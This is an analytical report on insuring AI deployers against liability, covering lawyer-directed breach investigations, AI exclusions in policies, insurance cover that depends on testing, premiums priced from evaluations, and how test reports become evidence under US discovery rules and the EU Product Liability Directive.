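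American law gives a company good reason to put a lawyer in charge of investigating a breach. Attorney–client privilege keeps a client's communications with its lawyer confidential, and can also cover a consultant who helps the lawyer give legal advice. Work-product immunity protects material that a party's lawyers or consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Customers who sue over a breach can probably obtain the investigators' report if the company hired them itself to repair its network, but the report may stay confidential if an outside lawyer hired them.

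That protection is uncertain. Courts consider who hired, supervised and paid the investigators, what service they provided, what they wrote, and who read it. Lawyers therefore try to make the investigation look like legal work rather than routine security work.

Interviewees said some lawyers told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted their direct contact with the client. Some lawyers insisted on investigators who did not already know the client's network, even though they had more to learn before they could help. Lawyers also let only a few of the client's employees see the conclusions. Increasingly, they told investigators not to write a final report at all, which leaves opponents with less to obtain if a judge rejects the claim of privilege.

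Lawyers often have this much control. They coordinated the response to more than 4,000 cyber incidents in 2018, and outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations that the security company CrowdStrike reported for 2020. One investigator recalled answering to a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and knew nothing about security standards for payment cards.

Suppose investigators discover that attackers used an old account without multi-factor authentication. A full report would help the company find similar accounts, saving it an average of $100,000 in future losses. But there would be a 10% chance that customers obtain the report and use it to win another $3 million from the company, an average cost of $300,000. The company therefore does better if the investigators explain the problem by telephone and write nothing down. The company can still close that account, but its engineers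 may never look for similar ones.

Lawyers routinely refuse to give insurers written details of a breach, because sharing them with a third party might waive their legal protection. An insurer with 10,000 clients could otherwise use these details to compare safeguards, adjust its questionnaire and warn other customers.

Yet insurers helped create this arrangement. Legal costs and settlements were among the largest expenses of early data breaches, so insurers brought in lawyers quickly. They kept doing so for ransomware, although lawsuits were less common and legal fees were a smaller part of the cost. Secrecy can save an insurer money on the current claim, while better data would help only with later claims, by which time the client may have moved to a competitor.

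The interviews are good evidence of how the practice works, since they include people on several sides of it. They cannot show how many later breaches a written report would have prevented, and some investigators may simply resent taking orders from lawyers. Most of the evidence concerns what happens after an attack, but the same fear can discourage testing beforehand. Schwarcz and colleagues cite Jeff Kosseff's 2016 argument that the rules of evidence discourage companies from paying for services that would prevent attacks.

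Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the confidentiality of a breach investigation whether or not a lawyer ran it. In return, breached firms would have to disclose specified forensic evidence. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. That would improve insurers' data. But a deployer might have to weaken its defence in court to get its insurance money, unless the law also protected the report.

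### Attacks that could hit everyone

Insurers could respond to ransomware by raising prices and tightening requirements. An attack on thousands of clients at once was a harder problem, because insurers could not tell how large the total losses might be. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. Trout puts insured losses at $3 billion.

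The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023, holding that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved. Merck and its remaining insurers settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez settled a similar dispute with Zurich in 2022, over a claim of more than $100 million.

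Silent coverage had left property insurers exposed to a cyberattack they had not priced. Specialised cyber policies could also be unclear. More than half of those Romanosky and colleagues examined excluded war, military action or terrorism, but insurers disputed whether such clauses applied to hackers working secretly for a state. In August 2022, the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its insurers that, from March 2023, their stand-alone cyber policies must exclude certain state-backed attacks, including those that significantly impair a country's ability to function. An insurer and its customer may still disagree about who was responsible for an attack, especially if no government names the attacker.

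These exclusions limit the insurer's losses without rewarding anyone for better security. A well-defended hospital loses the same cover as a careless one, so its insurer gives it no reward for testing its defences against such an attack. The hospital still has a reason to test, because it would now bear the loss itself. But if the loss would bankrupt it anyway, the exclusion makes little difference to its incentives.

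Woods and Wolff (2024) study other ways to transfer cyber risk, including reinsurance and products that pass it to capital market investors. These methods can spread a large loss more widely, but someone still has to estimate that loss.

### The case against relying on insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from this history that greater liability would do little to make many AI systems safer. They argue that liability would lead firms to seek insurance, but that insurers would struggle to price the risk or to get their customers to reduce it.

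Missing data is part of the problem. For years, American companies did not have to report most cyber incidents, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers at first covered mainly breaches of personal data, because state laws required companies to report those. Most AI incidents can also go unreported. Nobody may notice that a chatbot has been giving customers the wrong price, though a self-driving car crash is hard to hide. If a hacker used AI to find a weakness, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

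Insurers also find it hard to assess each customer. Most do not employ the technical experts needed to inspect an AI system seriously. Brokers and clients resist intrusive inspections, so an insurer that insists on one can lose business to a competitor that accepts a questionnaire. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers therefore base most cyber premiums on revenue or industry, and that customers learn from this that better security will not save them much.

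Even an insurer that could inspect thoroughly would need to know which safeguards to require. Claims records often do not show which safeguards a victim had, partly because lawyers keep that information private. Auditing and red teaming AI systems have broad support, but there is little agreement on which methods prevent the most harm.

Cyber insurers also limit how much risk they accept and leave customers to pay large deductibles, because an attack on a shared supplier such as Microsoft Windows or Amazon's cloud service could affect firms in every industry. A widely used AI model could lead insurers to do the same. Schwarcz and Wolff suggest that if insurers will not offer large policies, some companies may ignore the worst risks despite their legal liability.

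They expect insurers to focus less on preventing harm than on helping AI companies avoid paying damages, for instance by supplying lawyers or requiring symbolic safeguards. They prefer laws that make companies report risks and incidents, such as the one California adopted for large AI developers in September 2025. Incident reports would at least give insurers and regulators better data.

Their argument is less convincing for some deployers. The heater shop can ask its agent thousands of realistic questions, and most of its customers are not trying to defeat the system as a hacker would. An insurer could learn more from the results than from a network's security policy. But the availability of a useful test does not ensure that insurers will use it in pricing. Firms could buy penetration tests throughout the period that Romanosky and colleagues studied, yet 30 of the 69 pricing formulas did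 not account for security at all.

### When insurers might reduce harm

Trout accepts that insurers often fail to reduce harm and tries to identify when they succeed. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays. Insurers can reduce harm most where firms would otherwise take far too little care, for example because they could not pay for a disaster or are overconfident.

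Whether an insurer fulfils that potential depends partly on the policy's size. A $20,000 inspection makes little sense for a policy with a $15,000 premium, but may be worthwhile for one that could cost the insurer $200 million. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million.

The kind of insurer matters too. Nearly all the prominent successes Trout cites involve mutuals, which their customers own. A mutual's customers benefit directly when it prevents losses, and they may watch one another. Specialist insurers can also do well because they know their industry. Competition can discourage an insurer from investing in its customers' safety, since a rival can offer those customers a lower price once they are safer.

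Nuclear power shows that insurers can sometimes price a danger with few past accidents. A specialist American insurer inspects each plant and can add a surcharge for poor engineering. Trout cites a 1981 study that calculated from premiums that insurers expected one serious reactor accident in every 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000. A later comparison with actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But inspectors can't visit a rented AI model as they can a nuclear plant, and the model's design changes faster.

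Trout also prefers clear, strict liability, because it leaves insurers less to gain from legal manoeuvres. An insurer can save money under a negligence rule by hiding evidence that its client was careless. Carelessness doesn't decide the case under strict liability, so preventing accidents becomes relatively more attractive. This would weaken the motive for secrecy that Schwarcz and colleagues found, but not remove it. Wagner showed with chemicals that a strictly liable firm can still benefit from ignorance if victims need its evidence to prove what harmed them.

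Trout's study of cyber insurance is more favourable than Schwarcz and Wolff's account. American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of only 32.4% in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. Among insurers writing large and complex policies between 2015 and 2017, only about 5% paid out more than they collected. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which disabled Windows computers around the world, cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion but did not raise prices substantially. Trout concludes that insurers price cyber risk fairly well in total, but acknowledges that this is little evidence of whether they price each customer's risk correctly.

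The 2017 loss ratio is weak evidence that cyber insurers had priced NotPetya. Romanosky and colleagues put American cyber premiums at roughly $2 billion a year around that time, so a ratio of 32.4% implies about $650 million in total claims. Most of NotPetya's $3 billion in insured losses must have fallen on other kinds of policy or on insurers elsewhere. Merck, for example, claimed on its property insurance. Trout also treats a ratio below 40% as a possible sign of overpricing. Customers paid about $3 in premiums for every $1 of claims, and the difference may include a large ambiguity loading as well as expenses and profit.

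For deployers, whether a safer firm pays a lower premium matters more than whether total premiums are accurate. Illinois's flat fee would not have rewarded owners of safer tanks even if the total had been accurate.

Most AI deployers fit Trout's criteria for this kind of regulation poorly, because they are numerous and varied and usually need small policies that competing general insurers could supply. Trout expects little benefit from a law that made many developers and deployers buy broad cover with limits of around $100 million, because insurers would compete for customers and wait to learn the risk from claims. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to hold at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, ideally from a mutual. Trout therefore disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff mostly about those developers. A bank that wants $200 million of cover for its lending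 agent might persuade an insurer to examine its tests, but an insurer would probably send the heater shop another questionnaire.

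## The market for AI liability insurance: exclusions and cover based on testing

The heater shop's general liability policy may stop covering its AI agent before any insurer sends the shop a questionnaire about AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording to exclude this cover. A few specialists have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI, and some want evidence that the system works.

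### What the exclusions remove

The standard wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. ISO published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to adopt them. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for other kinds of policy.

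| Wording | Kind of policy | What it removes | Effect on the heater claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and harms such as libel, arising out of generative AI | Removes cover |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability | Only harms such as libel | Leaves cover in place |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Cover for products and completed work | Injury and property damage arising out of generative AI | Removes cover if the shop relies on this part |
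| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' liability, professional errors, and fiduciary liability | Almost any claim connected with AI | Little, since these policies seldom cover injuries anyway |

The descriptions of the ISO forms come from ISO's parent company, Verisk, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest form excludes any claim arising out of generative AI, however small a part AI played. If a shop assistant read the AI agent's advice about the heater and repeated it by telephone, the insurer could still refuse to pay.

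Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. In Lyons's example of a large AI loss, a badly adjusted camera system on a production line approves a whole run of defective parts, leading to thousands of identical claims. Such a loss could lead to a dispute over ISO's definition of generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses. If the camera system only sorts good parts from bad, a court might have to decide whether each pass-or-fail result is a "response".

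Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a firm could therefore lose its cover if a customer merely alleges that AI was involved. The exclusion also reaches claims about a firm's own AI policies and procedures, so a firm accused of supervising its AI badly would have no cover even if it had tested thoroughly. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusion wording for AI agents.

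None of these exclusions makes an exception for firms that test. A bank that could pay any likely claim still has a reason to test, as it does under the cyber exclusions for state-backed attacks. The heater shop has only $500,000 to lose, so the exclusion's main effect is to shift the other $1.5 million of a $2 million loss from its insurer to the injured family.

### How many policies exclude AI

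By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI losses, according to a count by the news outlet The Information. CSIS cites this count as a sign that exclusions could soon be the norm. Approval permits an insurer to use an exclusion, but a customer's cover doesn't change until the insurer adds the exclusion to their policy, usually at renewal. AIG, for example, secured the option but has said it has no current plans to use it.

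*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Nearly all concerned the kinds of policy that contractors and other small businesses commonly buy.

These figures also count filings, so if an insurer's two subsidiaries each filed an exclusion for two kinds of policy in 40 states, they could account for 160 records without having changed any customer's cover. Even a record marked "in force" shows only that the insurer may use the form in that state.

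Evidence from policy renewals is thin. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported on research showing that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI. So although exclusions had quickly been filed with regulators, most customers' policies probably did not yet contain them.

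Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects most kinds of policy to include some form of AI exclusion, but notes that a broad one makes a policy harder to sell when nearly every business uses AI. Brokers have objected to broad exclusions, and *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". Some British insurers have instead begun to state that their main commercial policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

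An insurer can also reduce cover without an explicit AI exclusion. The law firm Fenwick advises policyholders renewing in 2026 to look for changes in definitions and application questions. Some insurers cap what they will pay for AI losses, so a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $250,000 for a loss involving AI. A count of exclusions would not include such a policy, although the cap would leave the policyholder almost as exposed as an exclusion would.

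CSIS illustrates the retreat with a table that compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of policy and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. That percentage is misleading. Most of the gaps exist because each policy covers only particular kinds of loss. A directors' liability policy would not pay for a product recall even if no AI were involved, and a firm needs only one policy that covers its loss. CSIS also adapted the table from an analysis that the broker Aon published in 2023, well before the ISO forms existed. The table shows bodily injury cover as available under general liability, but CG 40 47 removes that cover.

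A shop that loses this cover may struggle to replace it. Businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO addressed cyber risk in its general liability forms, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI product in the licensed market. The shop would therefore have to turn to specialist insurers.

### Why insurers find AI hard to cover

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, assesses generative AI against nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner proposed in 1982 for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk.

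| Criterion | Difficulty with generative AI | Fails outright? |
|---|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Hard to establish without systematic testing | No |
| Maximum loss is manageable | One failure could disrupt many firms or a critical service | Yes |
| Average loss is moderate | Fines, lawsuits and lost reputation could be costly | Yes |
| Losses are frequent enough to study | Little data so far | No |
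| Insurer and client have similar information | Insurers struggle to verify a client's AI and its safeguards | Yes |
| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Loadings for uncertainty may price out small firms | No |
| Limits are acceptable to customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Some AI content is harmful or biased | No |
| Cover is legally permissible | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | No |

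One passage of the CSIS paper lists loss frequency as one of the three failures, where the Geneva Association's own summary lists average loss. Jia and colleagues expect that in the medium term AI losses will become frequent enough to study. They call their ratings inherently subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion.

A deployer's test results would give the insurer information that only the deployer now has, and could show whether failures occur at random or always in the same situation. They would do much less to limit the size of losses. The shop can limit what its agent refunds, but testing would not have reduced the losses from the family's injuries.

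Insurers could make the average loss more predictable by covering a narrower range of risks. The Air Canada award and Anthropic's settlement differ so much in size partly because one arose from a chatbot's false answer and the other from a copyright dispute. An insurer that covered only shops' AI customer-service agents would not have to pay for copyright settlements or faulty medical diagnoses.

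In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who influence their companies' insurance decisions in six countries, more than 90% saw a need for AI insurance. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it, but fewer than 40% of the smallest firms said so. The question was hypothetical, and more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed their existing policies already covered generative AI. Companies that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance, which gives insurers reason to fear adverse selection.

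### What underwriters know about their clients' tests

Insurers have often had to guess whether their clients test their AI. In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, asked its members about possible AI losses, ranging from bad tax advice to self-driving car accidents. In 71% of the 144 responses, the respondent thought it very or somewhat likely that clients had tested their AI in realistic conditions. Respondents considered clients' management of AI risk inadequate in only 18% of responses.

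The association warns that these are mostly opinions. Insurers often cannot tell whether a client uses AI in its ordinary business, and they collect little information about it when they write a policy. In the example of a professional firm whose AI leads it to give clients bad advice, a third of respondents did not know whether firms were testing adequately, yet only 11% called the firms' risk management inadequate. No example received more than 19 responses, so the exact percentages mean little, but underwriters seem to have been giving clients the benefit of the doubt.

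Trout and colleagues argue that underwriters are too confident, citing a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The comparison is rough because the Lloyd's survey covered many kinds of AI, and a firm could test a simple chatbot well without any plan for autonomous agents.

The underwriters' confidence matters even if it is correct, because an insurer that assumes every client tests will charge careful and careless companies the same premium, and the careful ones will get nothing for their effort. Some insurers have started to ask about AI governance. Beazley's underwriters, for example, now require applicants to answer structured questions about it as a condition of cover. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, say that other insurers are considering pricing cover by how well a company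 controls its AI. But a company with an impressive governance policy can still have an agent that gives dangerous advice, and an insurer would need test results to find that out.

### Policies that depend on testing

The large reinsurer Munich Re has sold aiSure, a policy based on an AI system's measured performance, since 2018. The company's experts first examine the system. Munich Re and the client then agree on an accuracy or error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. For example, it has evaluated and insured an AI tool that screens mortgage applications.

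Suppose a bank uses such a tool for 10,000 applications a year, and each mistake costs it $2,000. Tests suggest an error rate of 2%, and the policy pays for mistakes above 3%. The insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate will rise to 5% in use. That would mean 200 mistakes above the threshold and a payment of $400,000, so the insurer's expected cost is $40,000. If longer tests on more varied applications reduced that chance to 5%, the expected cost would fall to $20,000. The bank would gain from better tests even if they confirmed the same 2% rate, because the insurer is covering the risk that the tool performs worse in use than in tests.

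The Geneva Association's report says that Munich Re bases its price on the model's error rate. This links the premium directly to a test result, but Jia and colleagues give no example of a client who paid less after improving its results. In the form they describe, the policy pays for the client's own financial losses without anyone having to sue, so it would help a bank whose tool approves bad loans more than one facing a claim from applicants the tool had unfairly rejected.

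Armilla sells cover closer to what the heater shop needs. The policies it arranges on behalf of two Lloyd's insurers, Chaucer and Axis Capital, pay legal costs and damages when an AI model underperforms, including when it invents false answers. The limit is $25 million per client. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers medium-sized and large companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. It also compiled the figures showing a 978% rise in such lawsuits, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject it measures.

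The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million of cover per client and has its own testing standard, AIUC-1. To be certified, a company must reach set scores in evaluations that outside testers repeat every quarter. It must also install safeguards against false answers, such as a filter that checks whether the source material supports an answer. AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

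Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and find that it is the only one with required scores. For example, ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (a different ISO), requires reliability tests but sets no pass mark. It is also likely to change only about every five years. Three AIUC employees helped write the comparison, as the paper discloses. The comparison relies on the standards' published texts, so it shows what AIUC requires but not whether certified agents cause less harm.

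Some cover still excludes the typical deployer. In 2024 the insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies, but mainly for companies that develop or run their own models. A shop that pays to use OpenAI's model may not qualify. AXA XL can ask a developer what data it used to train a model, but the shop would not know. Testing the finished agent avoids part of this problem, because the shop can measure how often the agent gives dangerous advice without knowing how the developer built the model.

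Other insurers offer AI cover with less emphasis on test scores. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and the state-controlled Chinese insurer PICC is piloting a policy for AI-generated content that infringes copyright or damages someone's reputation. A deployer may therefore be able to buy insurance without proving much about its system, which would leave it little reason to pay for a certificate.

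Medicine offers firmer evidence that insurers can reward safer practice. Anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling data on malpractice claims to find out what was harming patients. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices had their premiums cut by 15–25%, and that deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and drugs may explain part of that fall. The insurers also knew from past claims which practices would save them money, whereas AI insurers have few claims to learn from.

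### Test scores in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers base premiums on evaluations. Insurers would estimate a client's expected losses from test scores and from data on how much it uses its agent. They would then adjust the premium for the client's safeguards and industry, and add a charge for losses that might hit many clients at once.

A simple version of the first step would be:

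number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that lead to a claim × average claim

Suppose the heater shop's agent answers 200,000 safety questions a year. Testers ask it 2,000 and find two dangerous answers, a failure rate of 0.1%, so the insurer expects 200 dangerous answers a year. If one in 500 leads to a claim and the average claim is $50,000, expected claims come to $20,000 a year. If having staff approve the answers halved the failure rate, the shop could add that safeguard, test again and save $10,000 a year in premiums, whereas a premium based on revenue would stay the same.

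Tests supply only one of these numbers, however. They can reduce the need for data on past claims, but the insurer still needs some to estimate how many dangerous answers lead to a claim and how much each claim costs.

The failure rate is also uncertain. Two failures in 2,000 questions are consistent with a true rate from about 0.01% to 0.36%, so expected claims could be between $2,400 and $72,000. A larger test would narrow this range.

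Changing the test can matter more than making it longer. If another evaluator writes questions designed to trick the agent and finds a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives expected claims of $200,000. Both evaluators may have measured correctly, because they asked different questions. A shop that can choose its evaluator has a reason to prefer the one with the easier test. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain offer to assess AI, yet few if any are accredited by the national body that checks such firms.

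Insurers could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluator themselves, keeping the questions secret, and giving every client in the same business the same test. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, which would also limit clients' choice of evaluator. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers are well placed to judge evaluators because they lose money if a test misses something. But an insurer that demands a harder test than its rivals may lose clients to them before any such loss occurs.

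If the developer releases a new version of the model the day after the evaluation, the shop may be paying a premium based on an agent it no longer uses. With quarterly tests, the premium would be out of date for at most three months. But the shop's expected claims are only $20,000 a year, so an insurer could afford quarterly tests for such a small client only if they were mostly automatic or if many clients shared the cost.

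An insurer could still use test results to rank clients by risk, even if it could not precisely predict the dollar value of claims from each. Trout and colleagues describe research in which people tried to extract copyrighted text from comparable models made by different companies. The results varied greatly, apparently because some companies had better safeguards. An insurer that knew only the models' age and general ability would have missed this difference.

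Trout and colleagues also recommend charging by usage, because the amount of work that firms give to AI is changing quickly. AIUC's index of public AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident. Under a usage-based premium, the shop would pay more each time it gave the agent another job, so it would have a reason to stop using the agent for jobs that earned little.

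Trout and colleagues note that an insurer could also refuse a claim if the client had fallen out of compliance with the certification standard. This gives the shop a strong reason to keep testing, but it makes the insurance less dependable. If the shop misses a quarterly test and the family's accident happens the following week, the insurer may refuse to pay.

### When insurance costs more than it saves

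Even a well-priced policy may be an expensive way to compensate victims. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, has argued that strict liability could raise insurance costs by more than it reduces the cost of harm. This depends largely on what other insurance victims have. Many people already have health insurance, which pays without establishing who caused an injury. A liability insurer must also pay lawyers to argue about the cause, and for AI it may add a large ambiguity loading, an extra charge for risk that is hard to quantify.

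Suppose careful deployers still cause $1 million of harm a year. Under negligence, they owe nothing for it, and victims' own insurance covers the harm at a total cost of $1.20 per dollar paid. Under strict liability, the deployers' insurance covers it instead, at $1.80 per dollar paid. If deployers respond by testing more and cutting the harm by 20%, insuring the remaining $800,000 costs $1.44 million, up from $1.2 million, even before counting the cost of the extra tests. Harm would have to fall by more than a third for strict liability to lower the total cost.

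Policies that reward testing could reverse the result. If less uncertain insurers charged $1.50 per dollar paid out, and the policies led deployers to cut harm by 30%, the total would be $1.05 million. The argument is also weaker if the victims have no insurance of their own. A family without health cover would have to bear the cost of its injuries itself, and hardly anyone insures against a bank's AI system unfairly refusing them a loan. Geistfeld's objection therefore applies best to injuries that victims' own policies already cover and that strict liability would do little more to prevent.

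### Faults that every user shares

Insurers are least willing to cover a fault in a model that thousands of deployers use. Specialist insurers limit cover to $25–50 million per client, but every client could still claim at once.

Trout and colleagues advise excluding failures at the model provider, but to apply that exclusion an insurer has to know where a failure began. The agent may have told the family to run the heater because the model had a hidden fault, because the shop's instructions were careless, or because the two combined badly. Without detailed logs, the insurer and the shop could each blame whichever cause suited them. A deployer that hopes to rely on its policy therefore has a reason to keep logs as well as to test.

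The developers have little insurance with which to compensate deployers. If a shared fault cost 1,000 deployers $2 million each, OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay only 15% of the total, even if no contract limited the deployers' claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives, insurance companies that a business owns to insure itself. A captive may help a developer set money aside, but it adds no outside money unless it buys reinsurance.

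Trout and colleagues think private insurers could provide limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. They suggest several ways to pay for the rest, including a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government support. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop that would pay only if AI losses across the industry passed a high threshold.

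The usual precedent is nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover the full liability of commercial reactors at a price electricity companies could afford, so Congress created a federal backstop in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies set up an institute that inspects plants and shares information about incidents. Their mutual insurer gives discounts to plants that do well. Serious incidents later became much rarer, although regulators also tightened their rules after the accident.

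AI deployers would be harder to supervise in this way than nuclear operators. As CSIS notes, the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors. Their locations are known, a single regulator oversees them, and an accident happens at one plant. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of otherwise unrelated firms. A mutual of developers would be closer to the nuclear example, because it would have few members and they could inspect the models where shared faults begin.

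A backstop that covered every deployer on the same terms could lead deployers to test less, much as Illinois's flat-fee fund gave station owners no reason to replace old tanks. The government could require deployers to pass an approved evaluation to qualify. For a fault that deployers share, however, applying that requirement to the developer would be more useful, because the developer can repair the model.

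## What AI deployers do when a test result can become evidence

A test report that lowers the heater shop's insurance premium could also help the injured family win its case. Before an American trial, each side can demand documents from the other through a process called discovery. The federal rules cover anything relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case, and not privileged. That would normally include the shop's test reports, staff emails about them, and records of what the shop changed afterwards.

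### How one report can help either side

Suppose the shop's testers ask the agent 2,000 safety questions in March and get two dangerous answers. As before, this implies about $20,000 a year in expected claims. The shop could halve that by having staff approve the answers. The family's accident happens in June.

If the shop introduced staff approval in April, the report helps show that it took reasonable care. If it did nothing, the family's lawyer will ask what approval would have cost. If approval would have cost $6,000 a year, the shop passed up a precaution that would have prevented $10,000 of expected harm. The same report supports the shop's decision if approval would have cost $60,000 a year, though a jury may dislike the argument.

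A shop without any test records avoids the awkward question but has little evidence that it was careful. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used, and it lost the case. That decision does not bind other courts, but other deployers may have the same difficulty. Under strict liability, the shop's care is irrelevant, but the family could still use the report to show that the agent was defective.

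Knowledge of a danger matters most for punitive damages, which American states generally reserve for conduct such as malice, fraud or conscious disregard for safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, the jury heard that Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the lower sum in 1981. California and New York do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so a deployer there would have to pay them itself.

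#### Repairs after an accident

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 removes one reason to leave a fault unfixed. If the shop introduces staff approval in July, the family cannot use that change to prove that the shop was negligent or the agent defective. The family may still use it for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim that approval was impossible.

The rule gives less protection to testing than to repairs. Several federal appeals courts have let juries hear about a company's tests and investigations after an accident. If the shop repeated its 2,000 questions in July, the family might be able to use the results as evidence, though not the repair that followed.

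The rule also covers only repairs made after the injury in dispute. If another customer is hurt in September, that customer's lawyer can use the July repair to argue that the shop already knew about the danger. The deployer of an AI agent that serves customers every day can easily end up in the same position.

#### Testing through a lawyer

The shop could ask an outside lawyer to hire the red team. If the purpose is legal advice, privilege or work-product protection may keep the report confidential, as it can for investigators' reports after a cyberattack. But the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts. An employee who saw the agent give dangerous advice would still have to say so if asked under oath.

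A confidential report is also of little use as a defence, because a deployer generally can't show a jury the reassuring parts of a privileged report and withhold the rest. In 2024, a federal judge in the copyright case *Tremblay v. OpenAI* protected from disclosure the prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had used to test ChatGPT, except those behind the examples in their complaint. Those were the plaintiffs' tests, so the ruling does not settle how courts will treat a deployer's own red teaming.

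A deployer can run routine tests it would be happy to show a court and conduct more probing ones through its lawyer. This protects the deployer better than keeping all the results in a single file, but the people who could fix the agent may never see the most useful results.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine the AI system as well as the firm's files. A court would use the system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care and to help divide blame between developers, deployers and users. The shop could then lose in court for having no filter or approval step, even if it had no damaging report. Ignorance would protect the shop less, but the shop might install an impressive filter without checking that it worked.

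### Europe penalises withholding evidence

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), will give European deployers more reason to hand over their test results. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harm from defects. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service on or after 9 December 2026.

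Many deployers count as manufacturers under its definitions:

| What the firm does | Is it a manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on an agent and presents itself as the maker | Yes |
| Develops an agent for its own use | Yes |
| Substantially modifies someone else's agent, then supplies it or puts it into service | Yes |
| Uses an unmodified agent under the supplier's name | Normally no |

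A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set by product safety rules. If the rules set no threshold, the modification must both change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee and create or increase a danger. Turning a general chatbot into an adviser on gas heaters might qualify.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and data, except property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Only people can claim, not companies. The injured family could therefore use it, but a customer who overpaid for an airline ticket or a borrower unfairly rejected by a bank could not.

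ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm that sells an agent under its own brand is thus strictly liable for harm to people but not for money they lose. It notes that JPMorgan leaves an AI agent's losses with the customer. Where the directive applies, a contract can't limit the firm's liability to an injured person in this way, but it may still limit what the firm can recover from its model developer.

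The shop might argue that its agent gave bad information but was not a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument about a newspaper that printed harmful health advice. Courts may treat an interactive agent differently, because that case involved a printed newspaper and the previous directive.

#### Hiding a result and never having one

Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a European court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

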